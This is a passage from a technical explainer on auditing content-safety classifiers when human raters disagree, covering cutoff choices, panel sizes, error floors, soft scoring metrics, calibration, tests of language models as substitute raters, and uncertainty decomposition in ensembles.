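To get a reference label from response sets, Guerdan and colleagues add a cutoff, τ, and count an item as unsafe if at least that share of raters find "unsafe" reasonable. Both posts in the table count as unsafe with τ at 50%, but only the second does at 75%.

The value of τ is a policy choice. A company might set it low for messages about suicide, where missing a real danger is worse than showing an unnecessary banner, and high for insults, where it doesn't want to remove ordinary arguments. When raters are forced to choose one answer, they unknowingly make this decision each time they break a tie. The cutoff τ determines which answer is correct, so it is separate from the classifier's threshold, which determines which items the classifier flags.

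Someone also has to decide which label the cutoff applies to. In the second post, 90% of raters find "unsafe" reasonable, but 70% find "safe" reasonable too. A platform would take the post down if its rule is to remove whatever most people could reasonably call unsafe, but leave it up if its rule is to keep whatever most people could reasonably call safe. More votes won't settle which rule to use, so the auditor should get the rule from whoever owns the policy. The auditor should also write it down before scoring, because a developer who can try several cutoffs afterwards may well find one that makes the classifier look better than it is.

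### Choosing a judge by forced-choice agreement

In the final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks. Judges chosen by their agreement with forced-choice labels performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen using response sets. In a preprint of the study, which tested eight models, Mistral Small ranked first as a judge of toxic comments by response sets but seventh by forced-choice agreement.

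The problem arises when people and models break ties in different directions. In an example adapted from the preprint, 40% of raters accept only "unsafe", 50% accept only "safe" and 10% accept both. These raters break ties toward "safe", so the vote is 40% unsafe. Now consider two judges, each of which an auditor runs many times on the same item:

- The first judge has exactly the same distribution of response sets as the raters but breaks ties toward "unsafe". It answers "unsafe" 50% of the time.
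- The second judge accepts only "safe" in 60% of runs and both labels in the other 40%. It also breaks ties toward "unsafe", so it answers "unsafe" 40% of the time.

An auditor who saw only forced choices would prefer the second judge, because it matches the human vote perfectly. But with τ at 50%, the raters and the first judge would both count the item as unsafe, and the second judge wouldn't.

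Guerdan and colleagues also simulated 50 judges. When the simulated people and judges broke ties in the same direction, or the task was fully specified, simple agreement worked about as well as the alternatives. One rating per item on a fully specified task led to judges as good as those chosen with three ratings per item on an ordinary forced-choice task.

The main weakness of the study is that nobody collected response sets from people. The researchers had forced-choice data and simulated the rest with a parameter, β. For toxicity, β is the probability that a rater who didn't choose "toxic" would still have found it reasonable. If a share v of raters vote "toxic", the share who find "toxic" reasonable is

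v + β(1 − v)

Suppose 40% of raters vote "toxic", and a fraction β of the rest would still find that label reasonable. If β is 0.1, 46% of raters find the label reasonable, and if β is 0.2, 52% do. With a 50% cutoff, the comment's reference label therefore depends on β, which nobody has measured.

The choice of judge can also depend on β. In an early draft that compared five models on toxic comments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with the simulated human decisions when β was 0.2 or less, and Mistral Small agreed best when β was 0.3 or more. At 0.4, Mistral Small agreed every time, but this is weak evidence that it is a good judge, because a high β makes nearly every comment count as toxic. Once β reaches 0.5, every comment meets a 50% cutoff, even if nobody called it toxic, so a judge that flagged everything would get a perfect score.

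Given the 31%, the form of the question could matter a great deal, but its effect on real raters is still unknown. An auditor could estimate β by asking a sample of raters about the same items both ways, far enough apart in time that they forget their first answers.

### How often a small panel picks the minority's label

Response sets don't remove the luck involved in who happens to be on the panel. If 60% of a population would call an item unsafe, the majority of a random panel of three will call it safe whenever at least two of the three come from the other 40%. The probability is

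3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352

or about 35%. With five raters it is still 32%. The table gives the probability for other splits and panel sizes, assuming that raters are a random sample and vote independently.

| Split in the population | 3 raters | 5 raters | 11 raters | 25 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 35% | 32% | 25% | 15% |
| 70/30 | 22% | 16% | 8% | 2% |
| 80/20 | 10% | 6% | 1% | under 0.1% |
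| 90/10 | 3% | 0.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Going from three raters to five helps a lot with lopsided items and very little with contested ones. If the rater population splits 60/40 on an item, an auditor needs nearly 70 raters to get the probability that most of them choose the minority view below 5%. For such an item, it may be better to report the split than a single label.

Small panels also make it hard to tell which items are contested. On a 60/40 item, three raters all agree 28% of the time and five raters 9% of the time, so some contested items will look clear. A panel of five will also split on 41% of 90/10 items, so a developer who cites one dissent among five raters has only weak evidence that an item is contested.

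### More items or more raters per item?

For an overall error rate, much of the noise in individual labels averages out. Suppose an auditor scores a classifier against each rater separately and takes the average. If there are N items with K raters each, and all ratings on an item are independent, the variance of that average is

(a + b/K) / N

where a is the variance between items and b is the variance between raters on the same item. With a fixed budget of B = N × K ratings, this becomes (aK + b)/B, which is smallest when K is 1. A rating of a new item improves the estimate more than another rating of an old one.

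Riley, Deutsch and colleagues found the same pattern for machine translation in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024). System rankings were more stable with one rating for each of n documents than with two ratings for each of n/2 documents. They had only three ratings per item, so they couldn't test large panels.

The formula doesn't apply to scores that compare a model's answers with the split of votes on each item. With one rater, every item appears to be split 100 to 0, and adding more items doesn't correct this.

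Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, simulated this trade-off. They fitted distributions of votes to real datasets and created two artificial models. One answered as the raters would, and the other did the same but with some of its answers scrambled. They then looked for the smallest total number of ratings needed to show reliably that the first model was better. The table gives their results for scrambling 30% of the answers, along with the number of raters per item that worked best with that total. D3code, the third dataset, has offensiveness ratings from people in 21 countries.

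| Dataset | Scored against the most common label | Scored against the split of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity survey | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
| DICES | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
| D3code | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |

Adding raters per item can make accuracy less useful for comparing models. With 2,500 ratings simulated from the toxicity survey, the better model had the higher accuracy in 86% of runs with one rater per item, 70% with five and 41% with 100. Larger panels make the most common label more predictable, which raises both models' scores and narrows the gap between them. With 100 raters per item, 2,500 ratings also cover only 25 items, so chance differences between items affect the result more.

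Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude from this work that three to five raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten. That advice is for evaluations that try to capture the range of opinion; for measuring accuracy against the majority label, they too recommend more items. Homan, Korn and colleagues, in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, likewise found that collecting as many as 100 responses per item could give more reproducible results than spreading the same budget over more items.

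I would be wary of designing a safety audit from the right-hand column of that table, though.

At 80 ratings per item, the 500 ratings for DICES cover only about six conversations, too few to show whether a classifier misses bomb threats. So few items are enough in the simulation because it scrambles answers at random, which makes the errors detectable in almost any handful of items. Real classifiers tend to fail on particular topics or phrasings, and finding those failures takes many different items. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't explore other kinds of error or check their results by collecting new data.

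### When the same raters label many items

The calculations so far treat every vote as independent, but in most datasets each person labels many items, and a strict rater is strict on all of them.

In the running example, suppose that the same two groups, with 60% and 40% of the population, give opposite labels to all 100 contested items. If the auditor draws a new panel of five for each item, about 32 items will get the minority's label, and that number won't vary much between audits. If the same five people label everything, there is a 68% chance that all 100 items get the majority's label and a 32% chance that all get the minority's. Classifier A's error rate is 6.5% with the majority's labels and 7.5% with the minority's, while B's is 4.5% and 12.5%. The auditor's choice of classifier would depend on who happened to be on one panel, and adding more items wouldn't help.

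Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect of this dependence by resampling real ratings in two ways. They either drew raters separately for each item, which breaks the link between a person's labels, or kept that link across the whole dataset or within batches of comments rated by the same people. On the toxicity survey, the number of ratings needed to tell two models apart by accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500 when the link was kept. For a score based on the split of votes, it rose from 500 to 1,000, and the best number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20.

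The effect was stronger on DICES when the researchers scrambled only 20% of the weaker model's answers. The difference in accuracy was detectable with 25,000 ratings when raters were drawn separately, but not even with 50,000 when each rater's labels were kept together. In the second case, a score based on the split needed only 2,500 ratings.

These results only partly support the advice to use one rater per item for accuracy. One rater was still best on the toxicity survey, but on DICES, with 30% of answers scrambled, 40 raters per item worked best, whereas *Forest vs Tree* had favoured one. The findings may differ because the two studies simulate votes differently. An auditor whose pilot dataset includes an anonymous ID for each rater could run the same kind of simulation on it instead of relying on a general rule.

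### Adding raters where they disagree

An auditor can give some items more raters than others. In the running example, five raters for each of the 1,000 items would require 5,000 ratings. About 91 of the 100 contested items would show some disagreement, and raising those to 25 raters each would require another 1,820. The total would be 6,820 ratings, compared with 25,000 if every item had 25 raters.

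If raters slip 5% of the time, about 200 of the 900 clear items will also show a dissenting vote, and the second round will need about 5,900 ratings instead of 1,820. The two rounds together still require less than half as many ratings as giving every item 25 raters, and the extra votes show which dissents were isolated. The second round should use new people. It is also a good time to use response sets, since the auditor knows that someone disagreed about these items and now needs to find out why. A random sample of the unanimous items should be included too, because about nine contested items will have received unanimous votes in the first round.

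## Which scores separate avoidable error from disagreement?

An auditor who has collected many votes per item can score the classifier against all of them instead of a majority label. Comparing the classifier's verdict with every vote shows how much of its error was unavoidable for any classifier. The auditor can also compare its predicted probability with the split of votes to see whether it distinguishes divisive posts from clear ones.

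### The error floor

Suppose 60% of raters call a post unsafe and 40% call it safe. A classifier disagrees with 40% of the raters if it flags the post and 60% if it passes it, so the lowest possible disagreement is 40%. The error floor is the average of this minority share over all the items in a test.

In the running example, all raters agree on 900 items and split 60 to 40 on the other 100, so the error floor is 4.0%. Predicting the minority label on a contested item raises the expected error on that item from 40% to 60%, and the extra 20 points are avoidable. Classifier A predicts the minority label on 45 items, which adds 9 expected errors per 1,000 items, and Classifier B does so on 10, which adds 2.

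| Classifier | Error floor | Errors on clear items | Avoidable loss on contested items | Total error against individual raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0% | 2.0% | 0.9% | 6.9% |
| B | 4.0% | 3.5% | 0.2% | 7.7% |

A now scores better than B, although B had the lower error rate against majority labels (4.5% to A's 6.5%). Under majority-label scoring, each departure from the majority adds a full error, however narrow the majority. When we score against individual raters instead, each departure adds 2s − 1 errors, where s is the majority's share. That is 0.2 errors at 60/40, 0.8 at 90/10 and none at 50/50. If the contested items had split 71 to 29, A and B would have roughly tied, and with larger majorities B would have scored better.

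A's lead of 0.8 points is also small. If the two classifiers fail on different clear items, that lead is about one standard error on a test of this size, so an auditor would want to test more items before choosing between them.

Both classifiers do worse than a typical rater. Two raters drawn at random would disagree on 48% of the contested items, so one rater's error rate against another is 4.8% overall. A classifier that made no clear errors and always sided with the majority would reach the floor of 4.0%, below the typical rater's rate.

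### Estimating the floor

Statisticians call the lowest error that any classifier could achieve on a task the Bayes error. The error floor is the Bayes error for the task of predicting a randomly chosen rater's label. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, estimate it directly from soft labels, with no model at all:

floor = average of min(c, 1 − c)

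where c is the share of raters who call an item unsafe. The formula uses only the vote counts, so a company could let an outside auditor calculate the floor without handing over users' private messages. With exact shares for 1,000 randomly sampled items like those in the running example, the estimate would usually fall within 0.7 points of the true floor.

Exact shares are rarely available, though. On a 60/40 item, the minority in a panel of five averages only 30%, because sometimes the panel happens to agree, and sometimes the 40% side wins the vote and the formula still uses the smaller share. The estimated floor for the running example would be zero with one rater per item, 2.4% with three, 3.0% with five and 3.8% with 25.

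Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, prove that this bias always makes the estimate too low. They also show that it shrinks quickly on lopsided items. With five raters, the average minority share on a 90/10 item is 9.8%, close to the true 10%. For a set of small photographs with about 50 labels each, they show that the bias is at most 0.28 percentage points, compared with 56 under the earlier guarantee.

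Small panels therefore make a classifier's avoidable error look too high. Avoidable error is total error minus the floor, and while the measured total error against individual raters is right on average for any panel size, the estimated floor is too low when the panel is small. With five raters per item, A's avoidable error would appear to be 3.9% instead of 2.9%.

Ishida and colleagues remove the bias by using extra information about which label most of the population prefers. The auditor then counts the votes against that label. If that preference is uncertain, one panel of five can choose the label and a second panel can supply the votes against it. The first panel will choose wrongly on about 32% of the contested items, which raises the estimate to 4.6%. The true floor of 4.0% lies between this estimate and the 3.0% from the simple formula.

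Rater slips raise the floor instead. If raters give the wrong label 5% of the time, the measured floor in the running example rises to 8.6%, even with unlimited raters. A's total error rises to 11.2%, and its developer could claim that three quarters of this was honest disagreement. But A's avoidable error only falls from 2.9% to 2.6%, because the slips inflate the total and the floor by nearly the same amount. An auditor should therefore trust the avoidable error more than the floor, or first remove the estimated slips with a correction like the disagreement deconvolution.

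A classifier's error can fall below the estimated floor. This happened on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, where a leading image model had an error of just 0.05%. Overfitting to the test set may cause this, but Ushio and colleagues point to a different cause. The people who supplied the votes saw shrunken pictures, while the original labels were, in effect, based on full-size ones. Moderation data could have the same problem. If raters see a post alone but the reference labels come from moderators who read the whole thread, the raters' votes will overstate how uncertain those labels are.

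Ushio and colleagues repair distorted shares with isotonic calibration, which sorts items by their distorted share and then finds the new shares that best fit one trusted label per item without changing the order. This works if the distorted shares rank the items correctly. Other forms of calibration can fail badly. Suppose half of the posts are plainly unsafe and half plainly safe, and a language model gives every post a 50% share of unsafe votes. These shares are perfectly calibrated, since half of the posts are unsafe, but the floor calculated from them is 50% when the true floor is zero.

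### Comparing a prediction with the whole split

Two classifiers can give the same verdict with very different confidence. Soft scores measure the difference by comparing p, the share of raters who call an item unsafe, with q, the probability of "unsafe" that the model predicts. The most common soft score is cross-entropy:

cross-entropy = −p log₂ q − (1 − p) log₂(1 − q)

The table gives this and three other scores for predictions on an item that 60% of raters call unsafe. Lower is better for all four scores.

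| Predicted probability of "unsafe" | Matches the majority? | Cross-entropy (bits) | KL divergence (bits) | Jensen-Shannon distance | Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | Yes | 0.97 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.40 | No | 1.09 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| 0.99 | Yes | 2.67 | 1.70 | 0.45 | 0.78 |

The prediction of 0.40 does better than 0.99 on every soft score, even though only 0.99 gets the majority label right. This is because 0.99 leaves a probability of just 0.01 for the label chosen by the 40% who disagree.

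Even a perfect prediction has a cross-entropy of 0.97 bits, which is the entropy of the raters' votes, a measure of how divided they are. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence subtracts this entropy, so a perfect prediction scores zero. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) notes that the raters' entropy doesn't depend on the model, so cross-entropy and KL divergence always rank models in the same order on a fixed test set.

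KL divergence has no upper limit. If a model gives "safe" a probability of zero and even one rater chooses it, the score is infinite. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, mainly used Jensen-Shannon distance instead. This is the square root of Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the average of the two distributions' KL divergences from their midpoint. The distance lies between 0 and 1, and swapping the model and the raters doesn't change it.

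Manhattan distance is the simplest to explain because it adds up the differences in probability across the labels. With two labels, the 0.78 in the table means the model was off by 39 percentage points on each. The soft Brier score squares the differences before adding them, which makes it more sensitive to large misses (*Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision*, 2026).

For ratings on a scale, Manhattan distance doesn't account for how far apart the answers are. If all raters call a comment "not at all toxic", a model that predicts "slightly toxic" gets the same score as one that predicts "extremely toxic". Wasserstein distance measures how many steps along the scale the predicted probability would have to move to match the raters. On a five-point scale, "slightly toxic" would score 1 and "extremely toxic" would score 4.

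ROC AUC has a soft version too. In *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025), an item that 60% of raters call positive counts as 0.6 of a positive item and 0.4 of a negative one. On medical images, scoring this way substantially changed the ranking of some methods. No classifier can reach a soft ROC AUC of 1 on contested items, because each one counts as partly positive and partly negative.

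### Soft scores in the shared tasks

The Learning With Disagreements (LeWiDi) shared tasks are competitions for systems that predict how people will disagree. The 2021 edition scored systems with cross-entropy against the raters' votes and F1 against a single label. The 2023 edition, described in *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023), used cross-entropy as the main score and F1 only as an extra. All four of its datasets were about harmful language.

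The 2023 results show why cross-entropy is hard to compare between datasets. The winning team scored 0.470 on Arabic tweets that three people had labelled for sexism, and 0.472 on English tweets that five people had labelled for offensiveness (both calculated with natural logarithms). The published shares of unanimous and split items imply that the raters' own entropy was about 0.22 for the Arabic tweets and 0.34 for the English ones. Subtracting this leaves about 0.25 and 0.13 for the system's errors, so the system was roughly twice as far from the raters on the Arabic tweets even though its two scores were nearly equal.

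Rizzi, Leonardelli and colleagues (2024), in *Soft metrics for evaluation with disagreements*, found that cross-entropy can produce paradoxical results and that Manhattan distance behaves more intuitively, at least with two labels. Suppose every rater calls a post unsafe and a model gives that label a probability of only 0.52. The cross-entropy is 0.94 bits, which is lower, and therefore better, than the 0.97 bits for a perfect prediction on an item where raters split 60/40.

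The 2025 edition replaced cross-entropy with Manhattan distance for unordered labels and Wasserstein distance for ratings on a scale (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*). In a separate track, systems predicted each rater's label. Opt-ICL, which took first place in both tracks, used a fine-tuned language model and gave it examples of each rater's past labels. The table compares its results on predicting how raters split with the best result on each dataset and with a baseline that gave every item the same distribution.

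| Task | Score | Opt-ICL | Best system | Same distribution for every item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | Manhattan | 0.422 | 0.422 | 0.518 |
| Natural language inference | Manhattan, averaged over labels | 0.449 | 0.233 | 0.595 |
| Sarcasm, rated 1 to 6 | Wasserstein | 0.746 | 0.746 | 1.170 |
| Paraphrase, rated −5 to 5 | Wasserstein | 1.200 | 0.983 | 3.231 |

On irony, Opt-ICL missed the raters' split by 21 points on average, only slightly better than the 26 points for a baseline that ignored the text. No system could have come close to zero, because each item had only about five raters. If the population splits 60/40 on an item, a system that predicts exactly 60/40 will still miss the split of a five-person panel by about 17 points on average (0.33 when summed over both labels), because of who happens to be on the panel.

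Predicting individual raters' labels was also hard. Opt-ICL got 28.9% of the irony labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for a baseline that always gave the most frequent label. No other team did significantly better than that baseline. Every rater in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show how well the systems would predict a new person's labels. None of the 2025 datasets was about harm, so the results are only indirect evidence about safety classifiers.

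### How soft scores mislead

When panels are small, a model can improve its expected Manhattan distance by being overconfident. Suppose 90% of a population would call a post unsafe. All five members of a panel will call it unsafe 59% of the time, so a model gets the best expected Manhattan distance by predicting 100%, not 90%. With the soft Brier score or cross-entropy, predicting 90% gets the best expected score whatever the panel size. In the 2025 irony task, the PromotionGo team trained its system on the absolute differences that make up Manhattan distance, and tied for first place. An auditor with only three to five raters per item should therefore prefer the soft Brier score.

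A model can also improve its average score by hedging on every item. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, tested this on natural language inference items with 100 votes each. Training on majority labels gave a KL divergence of 0.226 from the raters' votes. Label smoothing, which reduces confidence in the training labels by the same amount on every item, cut this to as little as 0.175 without using any information about which items were contested. The smoothed model's uncertainty followed rater disagreement no more closely than before. Training on the raters' actual vote splits reduced the divergence to 0.136.

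The model with the heaviest smoothing did slightly better than the one trained on real splits on the most divisive third of items (0.143 against 0.167) but far worse on the clearest third (0.265 against 0.121). A classifier that gives uncertain scores to obvious bomb threats could likewise get a respectable average by doing well on contested items, so an auditor should report soft scores for clear and contested items separately.

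The number of raters matters more for some soft scores than for others. In Kohli's experiments, training on about 10 votes per item achieved most of the improvement in KL divergence that 100 votes did, but models needed 20 to 50 votes per item to learn which items people disagree about. Kohli expects the exact numbers to vary between tasks, though an exploratory test on the DICES-990 safety conversations showed a similar pattern.

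Soft scores also don't reflect who disagrees. One of the 2023 datasets contains tweets about Brexit, labelled for hate speech by three Muslim immigrants in the UK and three people in a control group. Whenever the two groups split completely, the immigrants saw hate and the control group didn't. The soft label for each of these tweets is 50/50, the same as if six people from similar backgrounds had split evenly. A model could predict all of these soft labels perfectly and still output the control group's label whenever it had to choose one.

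### Calibration against the majority

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), groups predictions by confidence. It then averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighting each group by its size.

When raters disagree, a model's expected calibration error (ECE) depends on what counts as the correct label. Suppose a model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.60 on every item that 60% of raters call unsafe. Its probabilities match the raters exactly, but if the majority label counts as correct, its accuracy on these items is 100% and its confidence is 60%, so it looks 40 points underconfident. Its ECE would improve only if it gave "unsafe" a higher probability than the share of raters who chose that label.

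The same perfect model looks more underconfident as the panel grows. With five raters per item, the majority would say "unsafe" 68% of the time, and the model would look 8 points underconfident. With 25 raters, it would look 25 points underconfident.

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, demonstrated the problem on language inference items with 100 votes each. They compared RoBERTa, a language model, with an "oracle" that simply reported the raters' actual split. The oracle had an ECE of 0.25, worse than RoBERTa's 0.14. (The dataset favours items on which earlier raters had disagreed, so the gap would be smaller on ordinary ones.)

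Temperature scaling, a standard fix that rescales all of a model's confidence by one constant, then lowered RoBERTa's ECE to an excellent 0.03. But the model's average distance from the raters' split, measured as half the Manhattan distance, only fell from 0.26 to 0.22. After rescaling, fewer predictions were very bad, but fewer matched the raters almost exactly.

Kohli found the same conflict when choosing between two models. The model trained on majority labels had the better ECE (0.036 against 0.098), but the model trained on the raters' splits had the better soft Brier score (0.079 against 0.118). An auditor who looked only at ECE would pick the majority-label model, even though its predictions match the raters' splits less closely.

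Calibration against a single label is still reasonable if the probability is supposed to estimate something other than how raters vote, such as the chance that a company's policy team would rule a post unsafe. If the team always rules the same way on a type of post, a probability of 0.60 is underconfident about the team's ruling, even if the public splits 60/40. To test whether the probability reflects the raters' votes, the auditor can calculate ECE against individual votes. In the example above, 60% of the votes would be "unsafe" and the gap would disappear for any size of panel. This is only a minimum standard, since a model that gave every post the overall share of unsafe votes would also pass.

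### Can a model stand in for a rater?

Auditors increasingly use language models for some of the labels, so they need to know whether a model agrees with people as well as another person would. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test for this that needs at least three raters and 50 to 100 items.

The test leaves out one rater at a time. For every item, it checks whether the model or the omitted rater agrees with more of the remaining raters, and a tie counts for both. The model counts as beating that rater if its share of wins and ties is significantly higher than the rater's share minus a margin. Calderon and colleagues allow this margin because human labels cost more, and they raise it from 0.1 for crowd workers to 0.15 for trained raters and 0.2 for experts because better raters are more expensive to replace. The model passes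 if it beats at least half of the raters after a correction for running several tests. On nine of their ten datasets, at least one of six models passed.

This margin is very generous for safety work. Suppose all raters agree on every item and a model gets 8% of the items wrong. Each rater's advantage over the model is then 8 points, which is within the margin for crowd workers, so with enough items the model passes even if its errors include every bomb threat in the test.

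The test also rewards siding with the majority. Calderon and colleagues prove that when the score is simple agreement, a model that always predicts the majority label does as well as possible. A narrow win counts as much as a wide one. In the running example, with a large panel, a typical rater's advantage would be 2.5 points over A and only 0.5 over B, so B would look like the better substitute even though A has the lower error against individual raters. When raters disagree a lot, the comparisons become noisy and most models fail. Calderon and colleagues think this can be a useful warning of unclear guidelines or unsuitable raters.

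*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes the original test's requirement that the same people label many items. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's label, and compares agreement in the mixed panels with agreement in the all-human ones. By default, the model passes if the test shows that disagreement rises by less than 10%. Models passed in 95 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, using the best prompt for each combination, but none passed on a hate speech dataset.

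Four models passed the test on the DICES-350 safety conversations. When Omar and colleagues repeated it within each of 13 demographic groups, only Gemma-3-12B passed in all of them. The other three, including Gemini-3.1-Pro, failed among Latinx raters. Those models may fit that group poorly, but a failure only means that the test couldn't rule out a larger loss of agreement. Human agreement in DICES-350 is also only 0.20, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test below 0.20, because in their simulations even random labels could pass once human agreement fell below 0.1.

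Omar and colleagues designed the main test for tasks that need one label per item. For tasks meant to preserve disagreement, they suggest a stricter version in which a model also fails if it makes the panel agree too much.

### One post, one decision

The obvious objection to soft scores is that a deployed classifier must decide whether to remove a post or leave it up. If a platform removes every post with a prediction above 0.5, predictions of 0.60 and 0.99 have the same effect on users, so a soft score that separates them measures a difference users won't notice.

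This is right for a system with one fixed threshold and two possible actions, but many systems have more options. A platform might send posts that score between 0.3 and 0.7 to a human moderator. If raters split 60/40 on a post and the model scores it 0.99, the post would skip that review. Thresholds also change. If the platform raises its removal threshold to 0.7, it will stop removing the post that scored 0.60 and keep removing the one that scored 0.99, even though raters disagree as much about one as the other.

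The error floor treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If a miss is λ times as bad, the policy with the lowest expected loss is to flag every item that more than 1/(1 + λ) of raters would call unsafe. With λ = 10, that is about 9% of raters. For a post that 40% call unsafe, passing it has an expected loss of 0.4 × 10 = 4, and flagging it has an expected loss of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. If A's departures from the majority were mostly flags on posts like this, they would be good decisions, but scoring against the majority label would count them as errors. When misses are this much worse than false alarms, an auditor should replace the error floor with the lowest expected loss.

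The choice of score therefore depends on what the auditor wants to know:

| Audit question | Suitable score |
|---|---|
| Does the classifier enforce the reading that the company has chosen? | Error rate against the policy owner's labels |
| How often is it wrong when raters all agree? | Misses and false alarms on clear items |
| How much could a better classifier improve on it? | Error against individual raters, minus the floor |
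| Is it making the right trade-off between misses and false alarms? | Expected cost against individual raters |
| Can its probabilities pick out divisive posts for human review? | Soft Brier score, separately for clear and contested items |
| Can it put the posts that most raters would call unsafe at the top of a queue? | Soft ROC AUC |
| Can it replace one person on a labelling panel? | Alternative annotator test, with a strict margin and a separate check for clear errors |

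## How do uncertainty methods separate a model's ignorance from ambiguity in the case?

Scoring a classifier against the split of votes takes several raters per item, and an auditor can afford that for only a tiny share of a platform's posts. For the rest, the only evidence may be the classifier's own output, and a probability of 0.5 is hard to interpret. Raters might split evenly on the post, or they might all call it unsafe while the classifier outputs 0.5 because its training data didn't contain the post's slang.

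An even split among raters reflects aleatoric uncertainty, which more training data would not remove because the label varies even when the post is the same. Unfamiliar slang causes epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge that more data could reduce. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) illustrates the difference with a weather forecaster, who can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or can estimate it at 20% but be very unsure of that estimate because of a lack of data. An auditor who could measure the two separately would treat high epistemic uncertainty as a sign of model failure and high aleatoric uncertainty as a sign of a contested item.

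### Splitting the uncertainty of an ensemble

The standard method needs an ensemble, which is a group of models that each predict a label for the same post. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which for a probability q of "unsafe" is

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

This is 1 bit when q is 0.5 and zero when q is 0 or 1. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the members' average prediction, and it always equals the sum of two terms:

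H(average prediction) = average of the members' H + mutual information

The average entropy of the ensemble members' predictions counts as aleatoric uncertainty, because it is the uncertainty that would remain if we knew which member was right. The mutual information between the label and the choice of member counts as epistemic uncertainty. It is zero when all members give the same prediction and grows as their predictions diverge.

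| Members' probabilities of "unsafe" | Average | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Half 0.95, half 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| All 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 |

An auditor who saw only the average of 0.50 couldn't tell the top two rows apart. The bottom row is more worrying, because the post could be a bomb threat in code words that every member misses. Total uncertainty would then be low and none of it would be epistemic, even though any rater who understood the code would call the post unsafe. A high epistemic term is therefore a reason to suspect the model, but a low one doesn't show that the model is right.

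The most direct way to get members is to train the same network several times from different random starting points, which gives a deep ensemble. Dropout takes less compute because it uses a single trained network and switches off random parts of it at each prediction, so repeated predictions differ. Bayesian methods start with a prior distribution over the network's weights, update it on the training data, and treat each set of weights drawn from the updated distribution as a member. Exact updating takes too much compute for large networks, so researchers use shortcuts such as the Laplace approximation, which fits a bell curve around the weights of one trained network and draws members from it.

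The choice between these methods can change whether uncertainty is attributed to the model or to the case. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, trained models to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, then tested them on near-squares. The increase in uncertainty was mostly aleatoric with a deep ensemble, which is reasonable for a shape between two classes, but mostly epistemic with the Laplace approximation. On random polygons, which neither had seen in training, almost only the epistemic term rose with the Laplace approximation, while both terms rose with the deep ensemble. Two auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same post just because one used a deep ensemble and the other used the Laplace approximation.

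Ensemble members can also all make the same mistake. If they count words but ignore word order, each must give the same score to "Report him, don't threaten him" and "Threaten him, don't report him". If such pairs are common in training, that score will be about 0.5, and the method will report about 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty on posts that no rater finds difficult. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Random Forests* (2020) uses the term "model uncertainty" for doubt about whether the chosen type of model suits the task. Retraining the same type of model from new starting points doesn't measure this uncertainty.

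### What majority labels hide

The aleatoric term measures uncertainty in the training labels, which may not match the disagreement among individual raters. Suppose 70% of raters would call each of many similar posts unsafe. If each post carries one random rater's label, a well-trained model learns a probability of 0.70, and its aleatoric uncertainty is 0.88 bits. If each post carries the majority label of five raters, the model learns about 0.84, and the term falls to 0.64 bits. With 25 raters, it falls to 0.13 bits, even though individual raters disagree just as much in all three cases.

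A classifier trained on majority labels can report almost no ambiguity on posts that three in ten raters would label the other way. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports that its aleatoric term, which estimates ambiguity, tracked human disagreement only on datasets whose labels recorded it. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trains one part of a model on prediction errors and another on ambiguity in the labels. This made the estimates of model ignorance and ambiguity much less correlated on five benchmarks, but the method still needs labels that record disagreement.

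### Two labels per item

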